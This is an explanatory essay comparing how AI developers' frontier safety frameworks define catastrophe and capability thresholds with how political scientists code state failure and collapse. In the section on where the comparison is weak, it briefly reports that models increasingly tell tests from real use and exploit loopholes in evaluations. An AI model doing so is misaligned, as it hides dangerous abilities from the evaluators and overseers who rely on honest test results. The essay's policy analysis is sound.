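# Defining catastrophe thresholds in AI safety commitments: lessons from the measurement of state collapse

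## AI safety thresholds and the problem they share with state failure

A frontier safety framework is an AI developer's policy for finding severe risks in its highly capable models and responding to them. These policies most often cover models that could help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or automate AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first such policy that September, OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed within a year, and by December 2025 twelve companies had one, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025).

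Most frameworks centre on an if-then commitment, in which a company promises to take a stated action if a model reaches a stated level of ability or risk. Someone then has to decide whether a particular model has reached that level. Political scientists have had a similar task since the 1990s, when they began classifying countries by whether they had suffered state failure, a severe breakdown of a state's authority or order. They have a long record of how such classification goes wrong, while AI developers have only a few years of practice.

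### One commitment, part by part

*If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) examines a single commitment in enough detail to show where decisions have to be made. Holden Karnofsky helped develop the idea of if-then commitments in 2023 and is not a neutral party. He discloses in the paper that he is married to Anthropic's president and has financial exposure to both Anthropic and OpenAI through her. His example is a composite that closely resembles several companies' policies but does not copy any of them.

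The condition, which Karnofsky calls a tripwire, is a model's ability to advise a malicious person interactively to the point where that person has a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. According to the footnotes, the person probably has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise. A substantial chance is, for instance, more than 10 percent. Karnofsky doesn't define how much damage counts as catastrophic, and offers only the Covid-19 pandemic, with an estimated 7 to 13 million excess deaths, as a point of reference.

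Nobody can run the test that would settle whether a model meets this condition, because it would mean giving people of that description basic equipment and the model, giving a control group only the equipment, and counting how many in each group released a weapon. Evaluators therefore use substitutes. They can set laboratory tasks of similar difficulty that use a harmless pathogen. They can have a human expert play the model over a chat channel to find out where novices get stuck, then turn the transcripts into automated questions. They can also quiz the model on chemistry and biology, and simple tests of that sort were the usual practice when Karnofsky wrote.

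The questions in a quiz of this kind are easier than the real task, so a model that does badly is probably below the tripwire, but a model that does well may or may not be above it. Testers can also miss an ability by prompting the model clumsily, and a model that has memorised similar questions can seem to have an ability it lacks. Karnofsky therefore proposes a buffer, in which developers would act when the tests suggest that the tripwire is near, without waiting for proof that the model has crossed it. Anthropic quantified such a buffer in its first policy. The company would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute (a measure of how much computation goes into training) and aimed for its tests to trip about sixfold short of the level it was worried about.

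Under the "then" part of the commitment, the developer may deploy a model with the tripwire ability only where a determined person would reliably fail to get the dangerous advice out of it. The developer may store the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained system, only where a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain them. A developer that cannot meet these conditions should neither deploy the model nor keep it, which probably means pausing development once warning signs appear. Words like "reliably" and "highly unlikely" call for judgement, so the "then" is vague as well as the "if".

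Karnofsky thought that the best models of 2024 were not close to the tripwire, but that it would probably never be possible to completely rule out the ability. The second judgement has held up better. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not exclude meaningful help to novices in developing biological weapons.

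### Harm, risk, capability and compute

Companies and legislators use "threshold" for four different things.

A harm threshold is an amount of damage that counts as catastrophic. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) closely examines Anthropic's first policy, which gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples. California's law SB 53 sets far lower figures of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

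A risk threshold combines an amount of harm with a probability. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, give a template: the likelihood that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. Aviation regulators set this kind of threshold by limiting the probability of catastrophic failure per flight hour. *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) points out that they can do so because they have accident data and know how aircraft fail. AI developers have no comparable history.

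A capability threshold describes something a model can do. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" level for biology and chemistry if it can give people with a basic technical background meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 could.

A compute threshold is an amount of computation used in training. When Anthropic backed SB 53, it described 10<sup>26</sup> operations as a starting point for regulation.

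The closer each of the four is to the harm, the harder it is to measure. A developer can count its training operations without understanding weapons or hacking, but the count has become a poorer guide to what a model can do. When EU officials drafted the AI Act, the first stage of training took 90 to 99 percent of the computation, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*, and adding more fairly reliably made a model stronger. Much of the improvement now comes from later stages and from synthetic data, which the usual accounting often misses. In December 2026 Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some at the frontier, with fewer than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> since June, as the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported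 in *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026).

Other single-number thresholds have similar problems. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that laboratories set common limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Laboratories would not pass each limit until they could monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea on Anthropic's behalf but noted that pretraining loss does not reflect what models learn in the second stage, reinforcement learning, such as how to write code and solve science problems.

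Most companies use capability thresholds. The Frontier Model Forum calls them a compromise because they are more closely related to harm than compute is, and easier to assess than the probability of a disaster. It considers compute useful at best as a first filter.

### What the companies promised

The closest thing to a common standard is a set of voluntary commitments by sixteen companies, which the British and South Korean governments announced at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Under the text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a framework before the next summit, in France. Each was to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how it chose them, and check whether a model had breached or was close to breaching them. In the extreme case, the company would not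 develop or deploy a model.

Signatories could define their thresholds by model capability, estimated risk, existing safeguards or deployment setting. The text requires that it be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold, but it does not name an assessor. Companies may keep commercially sensitive details from the public, though they should share more with trusted parties such as their home governments. Alongside the companies, 27 countries agreed to work on shared thresholds for severe risks, according to the UK government's *New commitment to deepen work on severe AI risks concludes AI Seoul Summit*. Two years later, the leading companies still had no common set of thresholds. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) describes company thresholds as ad hoc, thinly justified and different in scope.

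Four more companies joined after the summit. An undated index, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, lists six signatories that had published no framework when METR compiled it, among them Mistral AI and Zhipu AI. For the twelve that had, METR's December 2025 survey shows how many share the parts of Karnofsky's example:

| Element | Policies that contain it (of 12) |
|---|---|
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
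| Testing that tries to draw out a model's full ability | 7 |
| Rules on when or how often to test | 9 |
| Safeguards on deployment | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |

Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, G42 and Microsoft) have every element in the table. Naver has conditions for halting deployment but no capability thresholds, while Magic has capability thresholds but no conditions for halting deployment.

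Anterola and colleagues were still citing these counts in July 2026, but some of the policies have been replaced since they were counted. METR counted version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, which version 3.0 replaced in February 2026. METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4, the ninth since 2023. The number of clauses is also a poor measure of their quality. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave twelve frameworks a median score of about 18 percent and found that commitments were often too vague for an outsider to tell whether the company had kept them. The newer versions are fuller, but Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) still finds that some lack quantitative thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides.

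### From evidence to a yes or no

In 2025 the Frontier Model Forum listed among its open questions how to determine that a model has crossed a threshold. The study of state failure began with a similar question. Marshall and Cole's *The Problem of “State Failure” and the Complex Societal-Systems Approach* recounts how the end of the Cold War drew policymakers and academics to the problem of unstable and collapsing states. State collapse, in which central authority has all but disappeared, is fairly easy to recognise. Many troubled countries have not reached that point, but have a government that controls little beyond the capital, or a civil war in one province. Anyone who wants to count failures, or find out what tends to precede them, must still classify each country as failed or not for each year. The State Failure Task Force, a research group that the US government commissioned in 1994,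 set out to do this.

The usual tool is a codebook, a set of written rules for sorting cases into categories, and the person who applies it is a coder. *Large Language Models Are Democracy Coders with Attitudes* (2025) reproduces an item from V-Dem, a large project that rates the world's political systems, on how many of a country's major print and broadcast outlets routinely criticise the government. The answers run from 0, for none, to 3, for all of them at least occasionally. A researcher who wants only two groups, countries with a critical press and countries without, must add a cut-off, the value at which a case changes category. If the cut-off is 2, a country that scores 1 is classed as having no critical press, even if it nearly scored 2. The coder must also decide what "routinely" means.

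A frontier safety framework is like a codebook, and whoever applies it to a model is like a coder. OpenAI's word "meaningful" leaves about as much to that person's judgment as "routinely" does. The aim in both fields is for different people to reach the same verdict from the same evidence, but sharing the evidence does not guarantee agreement. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (2026) gives an example in which the raters are language models. They scored political actors partly on whether the actors supported or opposed the regime's "foundational order", and the widest split in the data concerned Syria. Raters at both extremes stated that the armed movement HTS had overthrown the Ba'athist order and now governed, but they disagreed over which order the term referred to. In a blind check of the 22 most divided scores on that scale, also done by language models, 64 percent of the disagreement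 was attributed to this kind of difference in interpretation.

A better rule might have closed that gap, but better facts would not have. Two clear rules can also give different results for the same case, even when both are applied correctly. As Anterola and colleagues note, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold depends on additional expected harm at severe scale, while OpenAI's depends on what the model can do, so the same model can cross OpenAI's threshold without crossing Google DeepMind's.

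### Where the comparison is weak

A search of the web and preprint servers found no published work that directly compares AI thresholds with the coding of state failure, so the comparison is an inference that neither literature has tested. Kasirzadeh comes closest, treating Anthropic's first policy as a social scientist would treat any attempt to measure something unobservable. The unobservable quantity is catastrophic risk, the indicators (observable proxies for it) include test results, and the output is a safety level. Two standard questions are whether the levels track the real risk (validity) and whether different evaluators would assign the same level (reliability). Political scientists ask both about their codebooks. Kasirzadeh's argument is conceptual, however, and does not include a trial in which several evaluators classify the same model.

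Scholars of state failure usually code past events from public sources, and their careers do not depend on whether they classify a given country as failed. An AI developer judges its own model, and may have to delay a product or spend heavily on security if it finds that the model has crossed a threshold. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) lists among the main difficulties that companies may underestimate risks, deliberately or not, to stay below a threshold. Karnofsky, though sympathetic to the companies, does not expect voluntary promises to hold them back from large commercial opportunities in the long run.

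Some of the evidence that an AI system has crossed a threshold is also private. Anterola and colleagues observe that companies often rely on internal, proprietary tests, which makes it hard for outsiders to verify a crossing. By contrast, a historian who doubts that a state collapsed in a given year can consult much the same newspapers and reports as the original coder. Political scientists routinely have independent coders score the same cases, but such a study is difficult to set up when only the company has the test results.

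Researchers who code state failure can see how things turned out, but an AI developer has to decide whether a threshold has been crossed before any harm occurs. The safeguards exist to prevent that harm, and it may never happen anyway, so there may be no outcome to check the decision against. Models can also respond to being tested. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, which could let a dangerous ability go unnoticed. Governments falsify statistics too, but a historian with several independent sources has ways to correct for that.

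Scholars still disagree about state failure, even though they are disinterested and have hindsight and open archives. Developers could plausibly do worse when their verdicts rest on words like "meaningful". This is less plausible for the underlying tests, because developers can repeat them on the same model with another team or better prompts, while historians cannot rerun an event like the collapse of Somalia.

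## What counts as a failed or collapsed state

Much of the disagreement about state failure is over the meaning of the term rather than over what happened in a particular country.

### The main definitions

The sociologist Max Weber defined a state as a political organisation whose staff successfully claim a monopoly on the legitimate use of force in a territory. This suggests a simple test of failure, which is whether the state has lost that monopoly to rebels, militias or gangs. The test has no obvious cut-off, because statehood is a matter of degree. As Lambach, Johais and Bayer (2015) point out in *Conceptualising state collapse*, Weber thought that an institution exists only to the extent that people act in accordance with it.

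Rotberg (2003), in *Failed States, Collapsed States, Weak States*, judges states by the "political goods" they provide to their people. Security matters most, followed by courts and enforceable contracts, then political participation, then things like health care, schools, roads and a banking system. A weak state provides some of these and neglects others. A failed state does badly on most of them and typically faces a lasting armed revolt. A collapsed state, which is rare, has a vacuum of authority, and its people get security and services privately or not at all. Rotberg gives no numerical cut-offs because he thinks research cannot yet supply them.

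Lambach and colleagues object to defining states by the services they provide. Under such a definition, a government that chose to leave health care to the market would look weak, while one that relied on foreign charities to run its hospitals would look stronger than it was. They also think such definitions favour democracies, because the services counted usually include political participation or the rule of law.

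Other scholars reserve the term "collapse" for states that have lost several core institutions at once. Zartman, whose 1995 book *Collapsed States* gave later researchers the term, considers a state collapsed when its structure, authority, law and political order have fallen apart and must be rebuilt in some form. Power often passes to local groups, so collapse need not mean anarchy.

Lambach and colleagues turn this idea into a rule. A state has collapsed if, for at least six months, it has no meaningful capacity to make rules, control the means of violence or collect taxes. All three must be missing. They count a capacity as lost if there is one unmistakable sign, such as security forces that cannot hold the whole capital, or two out of three weaker signs. They started with 87 countries that might have collapsed at some point since 1946, narrowed these to 48 episodes between 1960 and 2007,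 and found 17 collapses.

They also quote a looser rule from the political scientist Jay Ulfelder, under which a state collapses if it fails to keep public order in half its territory, or in its capital, for 30 consecutive days. *Militarization, factionalism and political transitions* (Lambach, Johais and Bayer, 2020) reports that Iqbal and Starr (2016) use the years that Polity, an existing database of political regimes, labels "interregnum", its code for a complete collapse of central authority.

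The State Failure Task Force used the broadest definition. It began with a narrow one, the collapse of central authority for several years, but found fewer than 20 cases between 1955 and 1998, too few for reliable statistics. It therefore also counted revolutionary wars, ethnic wars, genocides and other political mass killings, and adverse regime changes. According to *Fixing failed states*, a critique of the concept, this produced almost six times as many cases. The Task Force also broadened the definition because lesser crises often mattered to US foreign policy too. These are good reasons to study more events, but they don't show that a country with a civil war has a failed state.

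### Four countries under five definitions

The table applies these definitions to four countries. Verdicts in italics come from the scholars named, and the others are inferences from the wording of each definition.

| Definition | Somalia after 1991 | Rwanda, 1994 | Colombia, about 2000 | Haiti, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of the monopoly on force | Failed | Failed | Failed | Failed |
| Political goods (Rotberg) | *Collapsed* | Not classified | *Weak* | *Weak* (a forecast from 2003) |
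| Three capacities lost for six months (Lambach and colleagues) | *Collapsed* | *Not collapsed* | *Not collapsed* | Probably not collapsed |
| No public order for 30 days (Ulfelder) | Collapsed | Probably collapsed | Not collapsed | Probably collapsed |
| The Task Force's broad list | Failed | Failed | Failed | Unclear |

Somalia is easy to classify. The dictator Mohammed Siad Barre had spent two decades destroying the country's institutions, and the civil war of 1991 destroyed the rest. The only disagreement is about when the state failed, which Rotberg thinks had already happened in the late 1980s.

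Whether Rwanda counts as a failed or collapsed state depends on how long the crisis has to last. Lambach and colleagues leave Rwanda out because it met all three of their conditions for less than six months, their minimum. They set that minimum to exclude short periods of disorder, such as the last months of a civil war. Rwanda would probably qualify under Ulfelder's 30-day minimum, and it is on the Task Force's broad list because of the genocide.

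Different definitions of state failure lead to different verdicts on Colombia, even when applied to the same facts. In 2000, the country had three private armies, and its government controlled about two-thirds of the territory. Rotberg writes that the state still ran schools and clinics, maintained infrastructure and kept its legitimacy in the part it controlled. He therefore classes Colombia as weak, and at one point as "failing", his word for weak states that are sliding towards failure. Lambach and colleagues find signs of collapse in only one of their three capacities. Yet the long guerrilla war is enough to put Colombia on the Task Force's list, and the state had failed under any definition that requires a full monopoly of force.

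Haiti shows how a definition can go wrong when circumstances change. Rotberg predicted that it would stay weak without failing, because it lacked the ethnic or religious divisions he thought failure required. But by 2024, gangs held roughly 80 percent of the capital, Port-au-Prince, according to UN estimates, and the country had no nationally elected officials. Under Lambach and colleagues' rule, the state would have lost control of violence, but it still collected some taxes and a transitional council still issued decrees. The Task Force's list also fits badly, because gang violence is not clearly a revolutionary or an ethnic war. Rotberg's later definition, in *Disorder in the Ranks* (2009), requires only that a state deliver very few political goods and have lost its monopoly on violence. By that standard, Haiti in 2024 had failed, contrary to his forecast.

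Scholars agree more often about collapse than about failure. Rotberg names seven countries that had collapsed at some point before 2003, and six of them are also among Lambach and colleagues' 17 cases. Rotberg says the seventh, Nigeria, collapsed in the 1990s, but Lambach and colleagues concluded that in 1993 it had not lost any of the three capacities.

### Whether to keep the term

Call (2008), in *The Fallacy of the ‘Failed State’*, argues that scholars and officials use "failed state" in so many ways that they should abandon the term. One of his objections is that, by combining so many criteria, it throws "a monolithic cloak over disparate problems that require tailored solutions" (quoted in Tikuisis and Carment, 2016, *Categorization of States Beyond Strong and Weak*). A government that cannot pay its teachers needs money and administrators, but the same aid would do little for a government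 that its people regard as illegitimate, and might help it repress them.

Call proposed assessing gaps in a state's capacity, legitimacy and security separately. He reserved "collapse" for countries where the whole state apparatus has ceased to exist for several months and citizens do not know where to get a recognised passport. Tikuisis and Carment similarly score 178 countries on authority, legitimacy and capacity. They find 28 that are "impoverished", with little capacity but moderate authority and legitimacy, and 16 "brittle", with weak legitimacy but stronger authority and capacity. A single ranking from strong to weak can place an impoverished country next to a brittle one, although the first mainly needs resources and the second is at risk of a sudden change of regime.

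Rotberg defended the term in *Failed States*, a 2014 essay for E-International Relations, against another critic, Michael Mazarr, who had complained that the concept lacked a rigorous definition. Rotberg replied that the two-condition definition was rigorous and that researchers could apply it with objective statistics such as maternal mortality, paved roads and deaths in combat. He blamed much of the confusion on the Failed States Index, a popular annual ranking by the Fund for Peace, a research organisation in Washington. He argued that the term was worth keeping because it directs attention to the countries that most need outside help.

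This is a fair answer to the charge of vagueness, though Rotberg has not always applied his definition consistently. In 2003 he wrote that a state could fail without violence, yet he kept Zimbabwe off his list of failed states because it had no widespread insurgency. His reply is a much weaker answer to Call. The ten countries on his 2014 list include Pakistan, which had nuclear weapons and a powerful army, and the Central African Republic, which had neither. Even if a precise definition covered both countries, a foreign government could not use it to work out what to do about either.

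In 2020, Lambach and colleagues accepted Call's criticism of "failure", dropped that broader category and studied only collapse. This made their cases more alike, but they had only 15 to analyse and did not assess how badly off the remaining countries were.

### What is wrong with the indexes

Many governments and aid agencies want that information, so several organisations publish indexes that rank countries by how well their states perform. Gutiérrez Sanín (2009), in *The Quandaries of Coding and Ranking*, divides the faults of these indexes into those that better work could fix and those inherent in the task.

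One fixable fault is including the causes or effects of state failure in its definition. The Fund for Peace, for example, includes environmental decay and economic decline in its index. If a researcher uses the index to test whether economic decline leads to state failure, the answer is bound to be at least partly yes, because a declining economy has already worsened the country's score. Gutiérrez Sanín quotes a related criticism of the Task Force by the political scientists King and Zeng. They argued that some of its supposed causes of failure, such as infant mortality, were signs that a state had already failed, while the events it counted as failures, such as genocide, were consequences.

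Researchers also tend to define state failure by listing what notorious cases such as Somalia, Bosnia or Liberia had in common. Such a definition works well for countries that resemble those cases but may not work for less extreme ones, or for states in trouble for other reasons. Gutiérrez Sanín notes that the Fund for Peace gave North Korea and Congo similar scores, although North Koreans suffered from a pervasive state and the Congolese from a largely absent one.

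The first built-in problem is ambiguity. Definitions of state failure depend on words like "reasonable" services, "extensive" corruption and "sharp" decline. Researchers can replace these words with numbers, but then they have to defend the numbers. For example, if the threshold for war is 25 deaths a year, a country with 24 deaths every year for a decade counts as being at peace. Much more work went into defining Polity's terms than most, but Gutiérrez Sanín still finds phrases like "few institutional constraints" in its codebook. He concludes that social scientists will never remove all the ambiguity from such definitions.

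The other built-in problem is that when an index combines several measurements into one score, the same data can produce different rankings depending on how the measurements are weighted. Suppose Bolivia gets 5 for security and 2 for public services, and Colombia gets 2 for security and 5 for services. (The numbers are invented, but the countries and the contrast between them come from Gutiérrez Sanín.) If the two measures count equally, the countries tie at 7. If security counts double, Bolivia leads 12 to 9, and if services count double, Colombia leads 12 to 9.

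The weights affect how two countries rank against each other only when each does better than the other on some measure. Gutiérrez Sanín counted how often this happens. It was true of 12,982 of the 21,316 possible pairs of countries in the Fund for Peace's data, or 61 percent, and of 67 percent of pairs in a World Bank index of low-income countries. He argues that for each of these pairs, another reasonable formula would reverse the order without changing the order of any pair for which the weights don't matter. Better data would not solve this problem, because the makers of an index need an argument for their weights, and he found none in the literature or the codebooks. The Fund for Peace added up its scores, which implies that the return of enough emigrant scientists could offset a massacre.

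Lambach and colleagues avoid this problem by not adding anything up. A state that keeps any one of the three capacities has not collapsed, however badly it does on the other two. Their method still depends on judgement. They settled on two out of three for their weaker signs because a stricter rule missed too many real collapses and a looser one included too many false ones, so they must already have had a view about which countries had collapsed.

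### Disputes about meaning and disputes about measurement

Adcock and Collier (2001), in *Measurement Validity*, distinguish four levels that help sort out these arguments. The first is the broad concept, which includes all the meanings people attach to a word. The second is the stated definition a particular researcher adopts, the third is the indicators the researcher uses to classify cases, and the fourth is the scores the cases receive. A measurement is valid if the scores capture the stated definition. Checking the scores cannot show whether that definition is a good version of the broad concept, which is a separate question.

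Their example is an imagined rating of 5 out of 10 for democracy in Mexico before 2000, when one party had long held power. A critic who dislikes the rating might be objecting to the measurement, because the indicators fail to capture the researcher's definition of democracy, or to the definition itself, because it leaves out something important.

The disputes over Colombia and Rwanda are almost entirely about definitions. For Rwanda, the main issue is how long a collapse must last. Call's argument is also about the concept, so Rotberg could not have refuted it with better statistics on roads and mortality. But when Rotberg asks why the 2013 Failed States Index ranked Haiti among the ten worst countries in a year without a major outbreak of violence there, he is partly questioning whether its indicators work.

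Iqbal and Starr define state collapse narrowly, as the collapse of central authority, and measure it with Polity's "interregnum" code. NYU DRI's *Top 5 reasons why “failed state” is a failed concept* argues that this code mostly picks out wars and misses former colonies that never controlled their whole territory. Lambach and colleagues add that the Polity handbook gives coders no clear guidance on when to use it.

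These choices can affect what researchers conclude about the causes of failure. Lambach and colleagues compared three statistical studies and found that more democratic countries were more likely to fail in Iqbal and Starr's study but less likely to in the other two. The studies measured failure differently, but they also covered different countries and years, so the definitions may not fully explain the disagreement.

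Adcock and Collier allow a stated definition to be revised. Some scholars who defined democracy by free elections noticed that a few elected governments in Latin America had little real power because the army kept control of important matters. They added a requirement that the elected government be able to govern. Adcock and Collier call this a "friendly amendment" because it brings a definition closer to its own purpose without replacing it. The Task Force instead replaced its original definition, the collapse of authority, with a list of different events, largely because the original had produced too few cases.

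### The word "catastrophic" in one AI policy

Adcock and Collier wrote about political science, but their levels also fit Anthropic's first safety policy. This comparison is an inference that neither source makes.

| Level | State collapse, for Lambach and colleagues | "Catastrophic", in Anthropic's first policy |
|---|---|---|
| Broad concept | Everything people mean by the breakdown of a state | Everything people would call a catastrophe |
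| Stated definition | No meaningful rule-making, control of violence or taxation for six months | Devastation on a large scale that an AI model directly causes and that would not have happened without it, such as a death toll in the thousands or damage costing hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Indicators | Signs such as a government's flight from the capital | Tests of what a model can do |
| Scores | Collapsed or not collapsed | A safety level for the model |

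The gap between these figures and the much lower ones in California's SB 53 reflects a disagreement about how to define catastrophe, which no test of a model could settle. The objection that an AI system could do catastrophic damage to a democracy without killing anyone is also about the definition. Whether biology quizzes overstate or understate how much a model would actually help a terrorist is a question about measurement, and better tests could help answer it.

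The stated definition also has gaps. Like the definitions of state failure that scholars drew from Somalia, it relies on extreme examples and gives no minimum. A disaster with 5,000 deaths clearly qualifies, but it is unclear whether one with 800 deaths and $90 billion in damage does. Anthropic could have fixed this by amending the definition to set a minimum for each kind of harm and say how to combine them.

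A minimum would not help with the requirement that the disaster would not have happened without the model. If an attacker used a chatbot, a textbook and advice from a friend, investigators would have to work out what the attacker could have done without the chatbot before they could say whether the attack met the policy's definition of a catastrophe, however many people it killed.

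## How a codebook turns state failure into a yes or no

In October 1994 the US government set up the State Failure Task Force at the request of senior policymakers, who wanted to know what distinguishes countries that are about to fail. The task force aimed to find warning signs, and the levels at which they become dangerous, about two years before a crisis. Marshall and Cole explain that the Central Intelligence Agency funded the work, but that the scholars used public sources and gave their own views, not the government's. In 2003 the group became the Political Instability Task Force (PITF), partly because "failure" sounded pejorative.

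To look for warning signs, the researchers first needed a list of past failures. A team at the University of Maryland under the political scientist Ted Robert Gurr drew up the list and called it the Problem Set. Marshall, Gurr and Harff (2019), in *PITF*, give the rules for the edition that covers 1955 to 2018. It contains four kinds of event:

| Event | Episodes | Country-years |
|---|---|---|
| Ethnic wars | 92 | 999 |
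| Revolutionary wars | 75 | 599 |
| Adverse regime changes | 136 | 353 |
| Genocides and politicides (mass killings of political opponents) | 45 | 289 |

Many crises appear on more than one of these lists. For some statistical work, the researchers merge events that overlap or that begin within five years of the previous one's end. The Political Instability Task Force's merged list, for example, combines the war over Nagorno-Karabakh and a regime change between 1993 and 1995 into a single entry for Azerbaijan. Merging reduces the 348 episodes to 171 cases, so the number of state failures since 1955 depends heavily on whether events are merged.

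### When a conflict becomes a war

The codebook defines a revolutionary war as a violent conflict between a government and a political group that wants to overthrow it, replace its leaders or seize power in one region. In an ethnic war, the challengers are a national, ethnic, religious or other communal minority seeking a major change in its status. Riots between two communities do not count as ethnic wars unless they are about political power or government policy.

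Both kinds of war have to meet the same numerical tests. Each side must mobilise at least 1,000 people, who can be troops, other armed agents or demonstrators. The conflict must directly kill at least 1,000 people in total, and more than 100 in at least one year. Deaths from terrorism, rioting and government repression count as well as deaths in battle, so an unarmed movement can be a party to a revolutionary war if the government kills enough of its supporters. Marshall and colleagues mention the Chinese student movement of 1989 as an example. They leave out most of the movements that brought down the communist governments of Eastern Europe, because neither side used much violence.

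Suppose that a government and a rebel group, each with several thousand fighters, are in a conflict that kills 60 people in its first year and then 140, 90, 70 and 650. Coders generally treat open conflict as beginning in the first year with more than 100 deaths, so they start counting in year two:

| Year | Deaths | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | Not counted |
| 2 | 140 | 140 |
| 3 | 90 | 230 |
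| 4 | 70 | 300 |
| 5 | 650 | 950 |

Years three and four are below 100, but two such years are not enough to end a conflict. The total is 950, so this is not a war, and the country had no state failure unless it qualified in some other way.

If a human rights group then finds evidence of 60 more deaths in one village in year five, the total rises to 1,010 and the conflict counts as a war. Because the war began in year two, the coder must classify the country as failed for four years, including the two in which fewer than 100 people died. Nobody could have classified it this way at the time, because the running total at the end of year four was only 300.

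A coder could also get to 1,010 without new evidence. Under a different rule in the codebook, coders date a conflict from the first attacks or clashes if one side has deliberately adopted violence as a strategy. They date the Cuban revolution, for instance, from the month Fidel Castro and his followers landed on the island. If the rebels in the invented conflict launched a planned campaign in year one, the first 60 deaths arguably count.

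The rule for when a conflict ends has a similar gap. One passage says a conflict continues unless annual deaths stay below 100 for more than three years. Another says it ends once they have stayed below 100 for three consecutive years, and that any later fighting is a separate event. Suppose a conflict causes 600 deaths, then 20 a year for three years, then another 600. Under the first rule, this is one war with 1,260 deaths, but under the second it is two conflicts with 600 deaths each, too few for either to count as a war.

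Marshall and colleagues write that wars "can not be measured exactly but only estimated", and they have analysts compare conflicting sources and settle on a single estimate. Coders also grade each year of a war from 0 to 4 on the number of rebels, the number of deaths and the share of the country affected, and average the three grades. These grades are much less sensitive to small errors. Years with 650 and 710 deaths both get a 1 for deaths, so the discovery in the village would not change year five's grades. But coders grade only conflicts that have qualified as wars, so at 950 deaths the invented conflict would not be in the war data.

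### Genocide without a body count

Coders apply no minimum number of deaths to genocides and politicides. Marshall and colleagues consider the killing of a few hundred people as much a genocide as the killing of thousands, if the group was small to begin with. They require that the authorities be complicit, the victims be unarmed civilians and the killing last at least six months. They set a minimum duration because destroying a people takes time and implies a persistent pattern of action.

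They admit that the six-month minimum is partly arbitrary. Read literally, it would exclude the Rwandan genocide of 1994, because most of the killing took place within about a hundred days. Rwanda would still be on the Task Force's list because of its civil war.

This overlap is one reason Marshall and colleagues stopped updating the genocide list in 2010. Genocides rarely, if ever, happen without other major political violence, so the researchers do not need the list to tell whether a country is unstable. The other reason is that it is often hard to establish objectively that a state meant to target civilians, unless there is material evidence of an explicit policy. After the body count was dropped, coders no longer had to apply an arbitrary number, but they still had to judge intent, often without enough evidence to do so.

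### A fall of six points

A country can also count as failed without large-scale killing if its system of government breaks down or becomes sharply less democratic. The Task Force calls this an adverse regime change. In most cases the country's Polity score fell by at least six points within three years, whether through a coup, a decree or a referendum. An abrupt move from autocracy to democracy does not count. Marshall and Cole note that this preference for democracy is in line with official US policy.

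The Polity score rates a country's regime from -10 to +10. Coders give each regime up to ten points for democratic traits and up to ten for autocratic ones, then subtract the autocracy points from the democracy points (Marshall, Gurr and Jaggers, *Polity IV Project*, 2013).

| Trait | Most democracy points | Most autocracy points |
|---|---|---|
| Competition in choosing the chief executive | 2 | 2 |
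| Who may become chief executive | 1 | 1 |
| Limits on the chief executive's power | 4 | 3 |
| Competition between political groups | 3 | 2 |
| Restrictions on who may take part in politics | 0 | 2 |

Limits on the chief executive carry the most weight. If a president who was no more powerful than the legislature acquires unlimited authority, the country loses four democracy points and gains three autocracy points. This seven-point fall is enough on its own to count as an adverse regime change.

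The Center for Systemic Peace, which runs Polity, applied the six-point rule to the United States in 2025. It lowered the country's score from 8 to 0 as of 20 January, the day Donald Trump returned to office, and declared an adverse regime change. The judgment was the Center's own, as the Task Force had stopped funding Polity in 2020. Seven of the eight points were lost because the Center moved its rating of limits on the executive from the highest category to the lowest. *United States*, the Center's history of the country's scores, cites hundreds of executive orders and a 2024 Supreme Court ruling on presidential immunity as grounds for the change.

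The score is calculated from the categories a coder chooses. If the Center had decided that the president faced "slight to moderate" limits and changed nothing else, the fall would have been six points, just enough to meet the rule. If it had chosen one category higher, the fall would have been four points. The signs that coders look for can also conflict. A country can have both repeated rule by decree, which is a sign of unlimited authority, and an independent judiciary, which is a sign of slight to moderate limits.

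Other organisations rated the United States less severely. According to Pew Research Center, the Economist Intelligence Unit classed it as a "flawed democracy" in 2025, with 7.65 points out of 10, and Freedom House still categorised it as "free". These ratings measure somewhat different things, so they do not prove the Polity score wrong. Polity's coders may also revise their score. Under the Polity manual, scores can remain tentative for up to five years after a major change, and coders have already revised scores from the early 1990s because they had given too much credit to governments' claims of democratisation.

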